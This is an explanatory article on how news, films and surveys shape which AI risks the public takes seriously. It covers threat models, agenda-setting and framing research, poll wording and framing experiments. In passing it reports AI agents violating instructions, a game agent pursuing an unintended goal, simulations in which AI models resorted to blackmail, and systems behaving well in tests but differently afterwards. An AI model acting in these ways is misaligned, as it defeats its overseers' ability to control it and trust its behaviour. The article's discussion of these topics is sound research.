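# How mass media change which AI risks the public takes seriously

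## Threat models, media exposure and what counts as adoption

Public perception of AI risk covers which dangers of artificial intelligence people outside the field have heard of, how probable they think those dangers are and how much they worry about them. Researchers in political communication, who have measured the influence of news on opinion since the 1940s, study how news coverage, films, talks and celebrity broadcasts change these beliefs. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so many can judge from experience whether a chatbot makes mistakes. Hardly anyone has watched an AI system escape human control, so people depend on what others tell them about dangers of that sort.

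### The main threat models

A threat model is a person's picture of how AI could cause harm, including what goes wrong, who or what causes it, and who is harmed. The phrase comes from computer security, and AI developers use threat modelling in a stricter sense, to look for a system's vulnerabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists threat modelling among risk management practices. People who agree that AI is dangerous may hold quite different threat models, and five recur in public debate.

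In the loss-of-control model, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, though others find that implausible. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that cases of AI agents violating their instructions are accumulating.

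In the job-loss model, AI takes over people's paid work, and employment or wages fall. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed, meaning AI could perform or assist with some of their tasks. The studies they reviewed found no effect on total employment but falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.

AI companions are applications designed for emotionally engaging conversation. People fear that they could cause dependence and isolation and reinforce dangerous beliefs, especially in children. Research on loneliness among users is early and mixed, but the United Nations panel linked chatbots' tendency to agree with users to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths.

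Misinformation covers false or misleading content that AI makes easy to produce and target. People may believe the falsehoods or stop trusting anything they see. In experiments, AI-written text can change beliefs as effectively as human-written text. Bengio and colleagues found that manipulation has been documented in the real world but is not yet widespread.

Deliberate misuse means a person uses AI for fraud, cyberattacks, nonconsensual sexual imagery, or weapons development. A particular worry is that AI could give novices abilities that once took years of training.

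The categories overlap. A fake video in an election campaign, for example, is both misuse and misinformation. But they differ in where the fault lies. A system that escapes control is not working as its makers intended, whereas one that helps a fraudster is doing what its user asked, and one that replaces a translator may be working as its developer and buyer hoped.

That difference bears on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent on a game where a coin always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal nobody meant to teach it.

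Alignment priorities are the failures of AI systems that developers, researchers and governments work to prevent first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such priorities, with headings for loss-of-control risk, the downstream impact of AI systems, and the specification of what a system is for. Job loss is hardly an alignment problem if only the intentions of developers and users count, and a citizen who fears it most is then asking for labour policy. But if society's intentions count too, that citizen's concern is relevant to which systems companies should build.

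### From hearing of a threat to acting on it

A film or news story can affect several of a person's responses to a threat. Awareness means having heard of the threat. Perceived likelihood is how probable the person says the harm is. Concern is how worried they say they are when an interviewer asks about that harm alone. Salience is how high an issue ranks when the person must choose among issues or name the most important one. Willingness to act is how willing they are to do things like sign a petition or support a law.

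Ruth, a hypothetical school bookkeeper, watches a documentary about AI escaping human control. A researcher questions her the day before, the same evening and six weeks later.

| Question to Ruth | Day before | Same evening | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has she heard that AI might escape human control? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How likely does she think it is? | 3% | 15% | 12% |
| How worried is she about it, from 1 to 5? | 2 | 4 | 2 |
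| Which AI risk does she rank first? | Job loss | Job loss | Job loss |
| What is the country's most important problem? | Living costs | Living costs | Living costs |
| Would she sign a petition for stricter AI rules? | No | Yes | No |

Adoption means a lasting rise in how likely, worrying or important a person considers a threat. By that standard, Ruth has adopted the film's threat model in only one respect, because she still thinks loss of control is more likely than she did before. Her worry rose but then fell back, and she never ranked the threat as more important. A researcher who questioned her only on the evening of the film would conclude that she had adopted its threat model, while a pollster who asked only about the country's most important problem would find no effect.

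When people rank threats, extinction can move to the top only if another threat moves down, even if people worry about that other threat as much as before. Displacement is a fall in concern about one threat caused by attention to another, so detecting it requires asking about each threat separately. The distraction hypothesis, for instance, holds that talk of extinction reduces concern about harms AI already causes.

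Researchers have not always kept these measures apart. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that the terms perception, attitude, opinion and acceptance were often used interchangeably, although perception is how someone understands what AI does and acceptance is a willingness to use it. In the first study of *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given harm. They concluded that this question might mix likelihood with impact, and asked about the two separately in later studies.

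### Agenda-setting, framing, source and decay

Walter Lippmann argued in 1922 that people depend on the press for their picture of public affairs they cannot see for themselves. Two decades later, American social scientists studied the power of propaganda and found that it mostly reinforced opinions people already had. Researchers then began to ask whether news influences which issues people think about, even when it doesn't change their opinions.

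Agenda-setting is the tendency of the public to judge issues more important when they get more coverage. In the founding study, during the 1968 US presidential election, voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, named the most important issues, and their answers closely followed the previous month's news. McCombs reviewed the hundreds of later studies in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, and most comparisons gave a correlation of +0.50 or more between the media's ranking of issues and the public's, where +1 means the same order and 0 no relation. The influence has limits. Relentless coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, for example, did not persuade most Americans that it should count in judging the president's performance. Agenda-setting is strongest among people who find a topic relevant and feel unsure about it, as many people probably do with AI.

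A correlation between news coverage and public concern does not show which influences the other. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, tested whether coverage affects concern by altering the news. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came to Yale offices on four days to watch what they believed was the previous evening's newscast. For one group, the researchers had inserted a total of eighteen minutes of old stories about weaknesses in US defence. That group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems beforehand and second afterwards, while its rank in the control group did not change.

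In a second experiment, viewers who saw stories about pollution moved it from fifth to second in their rankings, but extra coverage of inflation had no effect. Participants had already scored inflation at 18.5 out of 20. A threat that starts near the top of the scale has little room to rise, so a small gain for a familiar worry such as job loss does not necessarily mean that coverage of it has little influence.

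These groups had only 13 to 15 members, and the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions to conditions, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Their importance score also added together how important people thought a problem was, whether they wanted government action, how much they cared and how often they talked about it. A combined score like this can hide a lot, as Ruth's answers show.

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by which aspects of a subject a message stresses. Agenda-setting would make Ruth think AI is a bigger issue, while framing would change whether AI makes her think of a cure or a catastrophe. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) start from Robert Entman's 1993 definition of framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them prominent, in a way that promotes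 a particular view of a problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. They compared a "social progress" frame, in which AI solves problems and improves life, with a "Pandora's box" frame, in which it runs out of control. In coverage from March to October 2020, they found the social progress frame in 55% of cases and the Pandora's box frame in 33%.

Brewer and colleagues point out that framing effects also vary with who is speaking. Because of this source effect, the same warning may work differently coming from a scientist than from an actor. Media effects can also decay, or shrink in the days and weeks after exposure. Iyengar and colleagues found that the effect was still present 24 hours after the last broadcast, when they gave their final questionnaire, but they didn't measure whether it lasted through the following month. The founding studies also date from a time when a few networks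 reached most of the population. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) expected another period of unsettled findings as society and the media changed.

### What different kinds of study can establish

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly split respondents into groups, show the groups different material and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the split is random, the groups start out alike, on average, in age, politics, existing worry about AI and even traits the survey doesn't measure. Differences in their answers therefore reflect the material plus random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

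Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three such experiments. Some read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. In the third study, the existential headlines raised the average rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, compared with the control group.

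Whether chance could explain a gap like that depends on how many people are in each group and how much their answers vary. With *n* people in each of two groups and answers with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the gap is *s*√(2/*n*). Gaps of more than about two standard errors rarely arise by chance. If *s* is 1 and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error is about 0.045, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.25. With 14 people in each group, about the size of the Yale groups, the standard error is 0.38, and chance could easily produce the same gap.

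Testing many hypotheses at once also raises the risk of false positives. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the material had no effect, is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of their headlines had any effect, about three or four tests would still be expected to come out significant by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so they adjusted their p-values upward to account for the number of tests. On a ten-point version of the capability question, the effect of the existential headlines had a p-value of 0.04 before the correction and 0.25 after it. On the five-point version, the corrected value was 0.01. The effect therefore remained significant only on the five-point scale, though the high p-value on the ten-point scale does not prove that there was no effect.

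Participants may also guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Iyengar and colleagues told their viewers that the study was about how people evaluate news programmes, and hid the key questions among many others. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for demand effects with more than 12,000 participants and argued that online survey experiments are robust to them. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) likewise conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. These findings apply less well to a lecture hall where the speaker asks for a show of hands before and after a talk, because everyone there knows which answer the speaker wants.

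A larger weakness of a before-and-after survey without a control group is that it can't separate a documentary's effect from other causes of change. Suppose average concern rises from 2.8 to 3.4 in a month among viewers, and from 2.8 to 3.2 among comparable people who never saw the film, perhaps because of a scandal in the news. The film then accounts for 0.2 of the 0.6 points, but without the second group, researchers would credit it with the full rise. Asking the same question twice might also distort the answers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston largely dismissed that worry in 2021, but their conclusion rests on six experiments with fairly practised survey-takers, according to *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments*.

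Comparing viewers with non-viewers does not solve the problem if people chose whether to watch. Because of this self-selection, those who buy a ticket for a film about AI catastrophe may have been worried already. Bartels (1993) adds in *Messages Received* that biases in people's reports of what they watch and read may produce false correlations with their opinions. Brewer and colleagues partly addressed self-selection by questioning the same panel of Americans twice and relating their news habits to later changes in support for AI. But people who follow technology news differ from people who do not, so their opinions might have diverged anyway.

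Two polls usually sample different people, so comparing them shows how opinion shifted overall but not who changed their minds. With 1,000 respondents in each poll and opinion near an even split, sampling error alone can produce a shift of about four points. A bigger shift may be real and still have many causes, because a film's release, a round of layoffs and a senator's speech can all fall between the two polls. Surveys of one kind or another still make up nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, and survey experiments make up 12.4%.

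Experiments give clear evidence about causes, but their conditions differ from ordinary life, which Bartels considered a serious limitation. Participants read what the researcher gives them, with no competing headlines nearby, and many would never have opened the article at home.

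## How the survey question decides which threat ranks first

How far a film or news story can move opinion depends partly on where opinion stood beforehand. US polls from before September 2026 provide that starting point, but their results differ on which AI threat ranks first. Job loss leads in some and misinformation in others, and very few people pick AI when choosing among all the country's problems. Much of the difference comes from the questions, because different threats rank first depending on whether a poll measures concern, perceived likelihood or salience, sometimes even among the same people.

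### Expecting extinction but leaving AI off the list

The gap is widest in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

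| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Of every 100 voters, about 27 expected extinction, and 2 of those 27 (7%) ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 4 of the other 73 (about 5.5%). If the two answers were unrelated, about 1.6% of voters would have given both, which is close to the actual 2%. Because the figures are rounded, the true overlap could be anywhere between about 1% and 3%. But even at 3%, only one in nine of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue. About four in six of the voters who ranked AI as a top issue did not call extinction likely, so they probably had some other threat in mind.

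The headline's "don't care" overstates the poll's findings. Because respondents could choose only two answers, the results don't distinguish a voter who would rank AI third from one who never thinks about it. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compared it to abortion, where polls before the end of Roe v. Wade gave little warning of how strongly voters would react afterwards. Many respondents may also never have considered the question before, and may not hold their answers very firmly.

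AI ranked just as low in other polls. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, while 46% chose the cost of living as one of their two. Yet many voters who didn't choose AI as a top issue still wanted something done about it. In the same poll, 43% thought AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity, 62% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 68% supported a law restricting AI to people over 16.

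The list of issues may also hide some concern about AI. Echelon Insights offered "jobs and the economy" as a separate issue, and 23% chose it. Anyone whose main fear about AI is losing work could reasonably pick that instead of "artificial intelligence", so job loss is the AI threat that a question like this is most likely to undercount.

In Gallup (2026), interviewers ask a random sample of adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words, without offering a list. People may name several. In July 2026, fewer than 0.5% of 1,200 respondents gave answers in the nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports 1% for August, which would be about a dozen people in a sample of that size.

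### Concern about one threat at a time

Misinformation often ranks first when pollsters ask about each harm separately. YouGov asked 2,177 US adult citizens such questions between 18 February and 1 March 2026. It found that 84% were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy and 79% about its effect on children's development, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. But YouGov asked about technology in general. Social media can spread falsehoods without AI, and a respondent worried about extinction may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

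In a June 2025 survey about AI, YouGov (2025) found that 43% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about it ending the human race. Only 16% were very concerned, compared with 63% for deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos and recordings, and 50% for growing dependence on technology. A headline can therefore make extinction look like a worry for nearly half the country or for a small minority, depending on whether it counts people who are "somewhat" concerned.

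*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated 16 AI concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation had the highest average, followed by scams and manipulation, and then authoritarian control. Job loss came fourth, superintelligence 13th and relationships with AI 15th. Many neighbouring items were too close to separate, so the exact rank of superintelligence means little, though it was clearly below the top three. Its average was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Only the possible suffering of AI systems averaged below 2.

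People who rated one concern highly also tended to rate the others highly. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Some of this may be general worry about AI, and some may be a habit of choosing high numbers. Either way, a person's rating of superintelligence partly measures something largely unrelated to it, so a high score may not reflect belief in that particular threat model.

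Job loss ranks first in the largest of these surveys. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64%, dependence on AI for thinking 56% and misinformation 52%. No other harm worried a majority, though each worried at least a quarter. Respondents cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue", the item closest to loss of control.

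Anthropic's 52% and YouGov's 84% a few months later don't establish that concern about misinformation rose, because the survey questions differed. Apart from the difference between AI and technology, Anthropic's respondents first had to pick a harm from a long list, and people can easily skip an item that they would have marked "somewhat concerned" if asked about it separately.

The way researchers combine the answers can also reverse the ranking. Anthropic counted the people who rated a harm at least 2 out of 5, while Travis M. compared average ratings. Suppose that 64 people out of 100 rate job loss at 2 and the rest rate it at 1, while 52 rate misinformation at 5 and the rest rate it at 1. Job loss ranks first by Anthropic's count, 64 to 52, but misinformation ranks first by average, 3.1 to 1.6. Real answers are less extreme, but a count still favors mild, widely shared worries more than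 an average does. The surveys also listed different harms, and dependence on AI for thinking, which ranked second in Anthropic's survey, was not among the 16 concerns in Clearer Thinking's.

A worry may also have little to do with a person's own experience. About a fifth of those who told Anthropic they were worried about dependence would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. This fits the idea that people learn of the threat from somewhere other than their own use of AI, but it doesn't show that they learn of it from the media.

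### Likelihood is a separate question

People consider job loss much more likely than extinction. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). This forecast does not show how much the prospect worries people or whether they rank it above other harms.

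Pew also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did barely changed, from 51% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%. A researcher who used only the general question about concern to look for an effect of news about AI and work would miss that rise.

People are also much more pessimistic about the country than about themselves. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 31% of workers thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, and 35% were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours. Travis M. found the same pattern for AI's effects as a whole, with 43% of participants more concerned for society than for their own lives and 2.4% more concerned for their own lives than for society.

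In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how likely and how concerning they found nine possible causes of human extinction, and the two questions produced different rankings. AI ranked fifth for concern (46%) but seventh for likelihood (44%). An act of God ranked third for likelihood (62%) but sixth for concern (42%). Perhaps many believers expect God to end the world and see no reason to be anxious about it.

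Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, suspected that respondents might take "concerned" to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. In a poll of 2,444 US adults that same month, it asked separately about likelihood and about worry in daily life. The figures from the two polls differed widely, even though both were taken in the same month.

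| Question about AI, April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Picks AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |
| Thinks extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| Thinks extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Worries at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects | Rethink Priorities | 28% |
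| Thinks AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, with no deadline | YouGov | 44% |
| Is at least somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov | 46% |

The samples and answer scales differed, so wording does not explain the whole spread. But the jump from 9% to 22% came from the same respondents, and only the deadline changed.

Numerical estimates are even less stable. In a public survey connected to the tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was about 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when people answered in odds, after seeing examples such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime risk of dying from lightning. Nobody can say how much of the drop came from the odds format rather than the examples. Few people can have had a settled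 figure in mind if changing the question lowered the median by a factor of 750,000. A documentary that raises viewers' average estimate from 3% to 12% may therefore have changed their sense that the danger is real without giving them a firm belief about its probability.

### Middle answers, lists and question order

A middle answer attracts people with mixed feelings and those who would rather not choose. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 37% were equally concerned and excited and only 9% were more excited, so the concerned outnumbered the excited by nearly six to one. If Pew had made the middle group choose and they had split evenly, the ratio would have been about 2.6 to one. In the same month, Echelon Insights offered likely voters "harmful", "helpful" and "unsure", and 43% chose "harmful" while 36% chose "helpful". The two questions also differ in other ways, but their results give very different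 impressions of how lopsided opinion is.

Survey results are more consistent on which view of AI is more common, negative or positive, than on the ratio between them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compared five surveys with different wordings, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, for example, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. Earlier polls sometimes differed even on which view was more common. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 48% expected more good than harm, whereas a Monmouth University poll two months earlier had found 9%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile machines.

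A list can remind people of threats they would not have thought of. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next century, and about 9% mentioned AI. A year earlier, YouGov let Britons pick up to three causes from a list, and about 17% chose AI. For climate change, 58% wrote it down and 38% picked it from the list. Rethink Priorities noted that nearly all its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two. That would lower every figure in the YouGov poll, yet the figure for AI was still higher there. Perhaps people find the threat plausible only once someone mentions it, or perhaps they already had it in mind but were afraid of looking silly.

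*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) uses both open questions and ratings. Some participants read a description of someone using a generative AI tool and had to name something that could go wrong. Others also read about a particular failure and judged how likely it was. Only the first task measures awareness, because people can rate a danger they hadn't heard of until the survey described it.

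Naming a threat can also raise concern. In an April 2023 poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov found that 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. This is odd, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity has reason to fear the end of humanity. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than the general claim it belongs to. But adding more detail does not always raise concern further. Travis M. gave half the participants a long description of each concern with examples and the other half a single sentence, and the average rating differed by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant.

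Question order made less difference than critics expected. In an earlier poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov asked about AI overtaking human intelligence, and about an open letter warning of "profound risks", before it asked about extinction. Critics objected that this would push people towards worry. For the poll of 1,000, YouGov moved the letter question later, dropped the intelligence question and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible. Concern was 46% in both polls. YouGov also tried three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in AI development, one of which included critics' case against a pause, and support varied only between 57% and 61%.

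The results also depend on who answers. Roser left out polls based on opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel. YouGov, Rethink Priorities, Clearer Thinking and Anthropic all relied on people who had signed up to take surveys. Anthropic's stated margin of 0.6 points covers chance variation in a huge sample, but not the possibility that people who join panels think differently about AI. Weighting helps with known imbalances. For example, The Argument's *How our surveys work* describes weighting respondents who voted in 2024 to match the actual result. But weighting cannot fully correct for traits that no voter file records, such as an interest in technology.

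### What each type of question can show about adoption

A single poll measures concern at only one time, so it cannot show whether people have come to take a risk more seriously. Even if researchers repeat the question in the same words after media exposure, how to interpret a lasting rise depends on what they asked.

| Type of question | What a lasting rise would show | What it would leave open |
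|---|---|---|
| Name a danger in your own words | More people think of the threat unprompted | How likely or worrying they find it |
| How likely is this harm by a given date? | People consider the threat more probable | Whether it worries them |
| How concerned are you about this harm? | People are more worried about it | Whether they rank it above other harms |
| Which AI threat comes first? | It has gained on other AI threats | Whether worry about it grew or worry about the others shrank |
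| What are the country's top issues? | AI matters more relative to everything else | Which AI threat people have in mind |
| Are you more concerned or excited about AI? | The balance of feeling has become more negative | Which threat caused the change |

MaxDiff belongs with the ranking questions, since people repeatedly pick the best and worst item from small sets. It can separate threats that everyone rates highly, but it cannot show whether overall concern has gone up.

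A survey question can also miss a large change in opinion. Suppose a film convinced a tenth of the voters in The Argument's poll who did not already think extinction likely that it was. The share expecting extinction would rise from 27% to about 34%. If the newly persuaded then ranked AI among their top two issues as often as those who already expected extinction, AI's share of the top-two answers would rise from 6% to about 6.1%. Sampling error on that figure is nearly a percentage point in a poll of this size, so a pollster who asked only about top issues would miss the film's effect.

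## What news framing experiments change

Someone who reads an alarming article about AI may come away believing in a particular danger, or may think worse of AI as a whole. These effects are easy to confuse because people who rate one AI harm as a high risk tend to rate the others that way too. Researchers can separate them by asking about both the harm in the article and harms it left out, though few framing experiments ask about both. If only the answers about the harm in the article change, the article has changed what readers believe about that specific danger. If concern about all the harms rises by a similar amount, the article has mostly lowered readers' opinion of AI in general.

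### Support for AI after a sentence or an article

Early researchers asked only about general support for AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment that tested one-sentence versions of the social progress and Pandora's box frames on 1,936 US adults. The Pandora's box sentence included a warning that AI could end humanity. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 after the progress sentence and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence. Neither figure differed significantly from the control group's 2.50. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55.

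Pictures had no clear effect alone, but they mattered in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) when the progress sentence came with images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri. It was lowest (2.22) when the Pandora's box sentence came with Skynet and Ultron, the murderous AIs of two film series. Brewer and colleagues later found that Americans used both storylines, and that their use of technology news predicted whether they mentioned each. Bingaman and colleagues asked participants only about developing, funding and banning AI, so the experiment can't show whether anyone came to believe that AI might end humanity.

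Longer texts seem to change opinions more. In a US experiment in May 2024, everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 people read nothing else, while 877 people also read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks and 829 read one on its benefits. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how bad or good AI would be for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. Compared with the control group, the risk article lowered the average of the five ratings by 0.80 points, and the benefits article raised it by 0.40. The risk article also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points.

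Jobs and public safety are specific enough subjects, but the researchers averaged all five ratings, so the result doesn't show which belief changed. The five-item scale had a reliability of 0.92, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 between a typical pair of items, so someone who expected AI to be bad for schools usually expected it to be bad for jobs too. The articles also covered much the same subjects as the questions, so the researchers couldn't compare the harms the articles mentioned with one they didn't.

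Readers of the risk article also became less inclined, by 0.22 points, to think that science can overcome almost any problem. Because the article was only about AI, this one result does suggest that it made readers more pessimistic in general. The sizes of all these effects are slightly uncertain because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so nobody was removed from it for this reason, and its members may have been a little less patient on average.

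### Before and after a packet of warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, cited that experiment when they decided to test explicit warnings. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and randomly gave each one of five reading packets, with seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published texts. Participants answered questions about AI, read the packet, took a short comprehension test and answered questions again. The researchers kept 815 people who got at least seven of the nine test questions right.

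Four of the packets were neutral explainers. Two were about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems, which suggest products or films. The fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, went to 97 of the 815. It combined an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news report about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

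Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can also support the idea that nothing changed. It compares how probable the observed answers would be if the text had an effect with how probable they would be if it had none:

BF₁₀ = p(data | effect) / p(data | no effect)

An effect could be of any size, so the researchers had to specify which sizes they considered plausible. For five-point questions, they used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point. They treated a factor below 1/3 as evidence favouring no effect, between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence of an effect, and above 10 as strong evidence.

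| Question | Change among Doomsday readers | Average change among readers of the other packets | Bayes factor for a change among Doomsday readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI's effect on society positive? (five-point scale) | −0.40 | +0.10 | 147,324 |
| How much can safety testing achieve? (five-point scale) | −0.32 | +0.18 | 36.87 |
| Might humans lose control of AI? (five-point scale) | −0.14 | −0.55 | 0.68 |
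| Will AI replace experts and put them out of a job? (share choosing this) | +9 points | +1 point | 2.60 |
| All six questions about replacing people (share choosing AI) | 0 points | 0 points | 0.14 |

A Bayes factor is the number by which to multiply the prior odds that the text had an effect, so it isn't itself the probability of an effect. If a sceptic put the prior odds at 1 to 100, the factor of 36.87 for safety testing would raise them to about 0.37 to 1, or a 27% chance, and the sceptic could reasonably remain unconvinced. The factor of 147,324 for AI's effect on society would raise them to nearly 1,500 to 1. A Bayes factor also doesn't measure the size of an effect. The factor for AI's effect on society is about 4,000 times the factor for safety testing, but the change in opinion is only a quarter larger.

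Doomsday readers' overall view of AI clearly became more negative. They also lost confidence in safety testing, a more specific change that matches their packet, which included a passage on AI systems that might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. But these Bayes factors come from comparing one group's answers before and after reading, so a demand effect or simply answering twice may have contributed. Readers of the other packets are a partial check, because they also answered twice and became slightly more positive on both questions. Doomsday readers ended up about half a point lower than these readers on each question.

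The loss-of-control result is harder to interpret because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after. Beforehand, participants judged whether AI can influence opinions, whether people may rely on it too much and whether it may become harder to override. Afterwards, they judged whether AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, whether humans may be unable to control its harms and whether they may be unable to turn it off. The later statements are more extreme, and agreement fell in all five groups.

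Measured belief in loss of control fell least among Doomsday readers, by 0.14 points, compared with about 0.35 among readers of the language model packet and 0.72 among readers of the recommendation system packet. The Doomsday packet may therefore have strengthened the belief by a few tenths of a point, while the harsher statements hid the rise. Alternatively, the neutral packets may have weakened it, since people who had just read about film suggestions may have pictured those when the researchers asked about turning AI off. The comprehension test also removed about 10% of the other readers but only 3% of Doomsday readers, so the groups were no longer strictly random.

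On jobs, the Bayes factor of 0.14 favours no change, but only one of the six questions was about people losing work. Others were about whether participants would want an AI doctor, or whether AI could adequately substitute for human company. A frightening text might make people less willing to have an AI doctor and more afraid that doctors will lose their jobs, which could leave the average of the two unchanged. The answers hint at this, since the share who would prefer an AI doctor fell by 6 percentage points while the share expecting AI to put experts out of work rose by 9, but both changes were inconclusive with so few readers. The packet also devoted only a few lines to jobs, in the report about Hinton, so it was a weak test of whether coverage of job loss makes people expect it.

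### Human-like wording

Hou and colleagues mainly tested the effect of human-like wording. Critics argue that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead people about AI and feed both hype and fear. The researchers prepared two versions of each neutral packet with the same content. One version used verbs associated with people and made AI the one that acts. The other used more mechanical verbs or described AI as a tool that people use. For instance, nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" in the first version, and nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them" in the second.

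How human the texts made AI sound had little effect on opinion, at least within one sitting, although their subject did affect it. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control and AI's effect on society. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. Small effects remain possible because the test compared no effect with effects of up to about half a point. For language models alone, the loss-of-control result was also inconclusive, and that is where talk of machines that think and decide might be expected to matter most.

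An experiment in Germany seems to contradict this. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication With and About AI*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people a news article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some versions described the chatbot as precise and objective, some as warm and empathetic, and some as neither. The machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale in articles that stressed AI's risks, but made no difference in articles that stressed progress.

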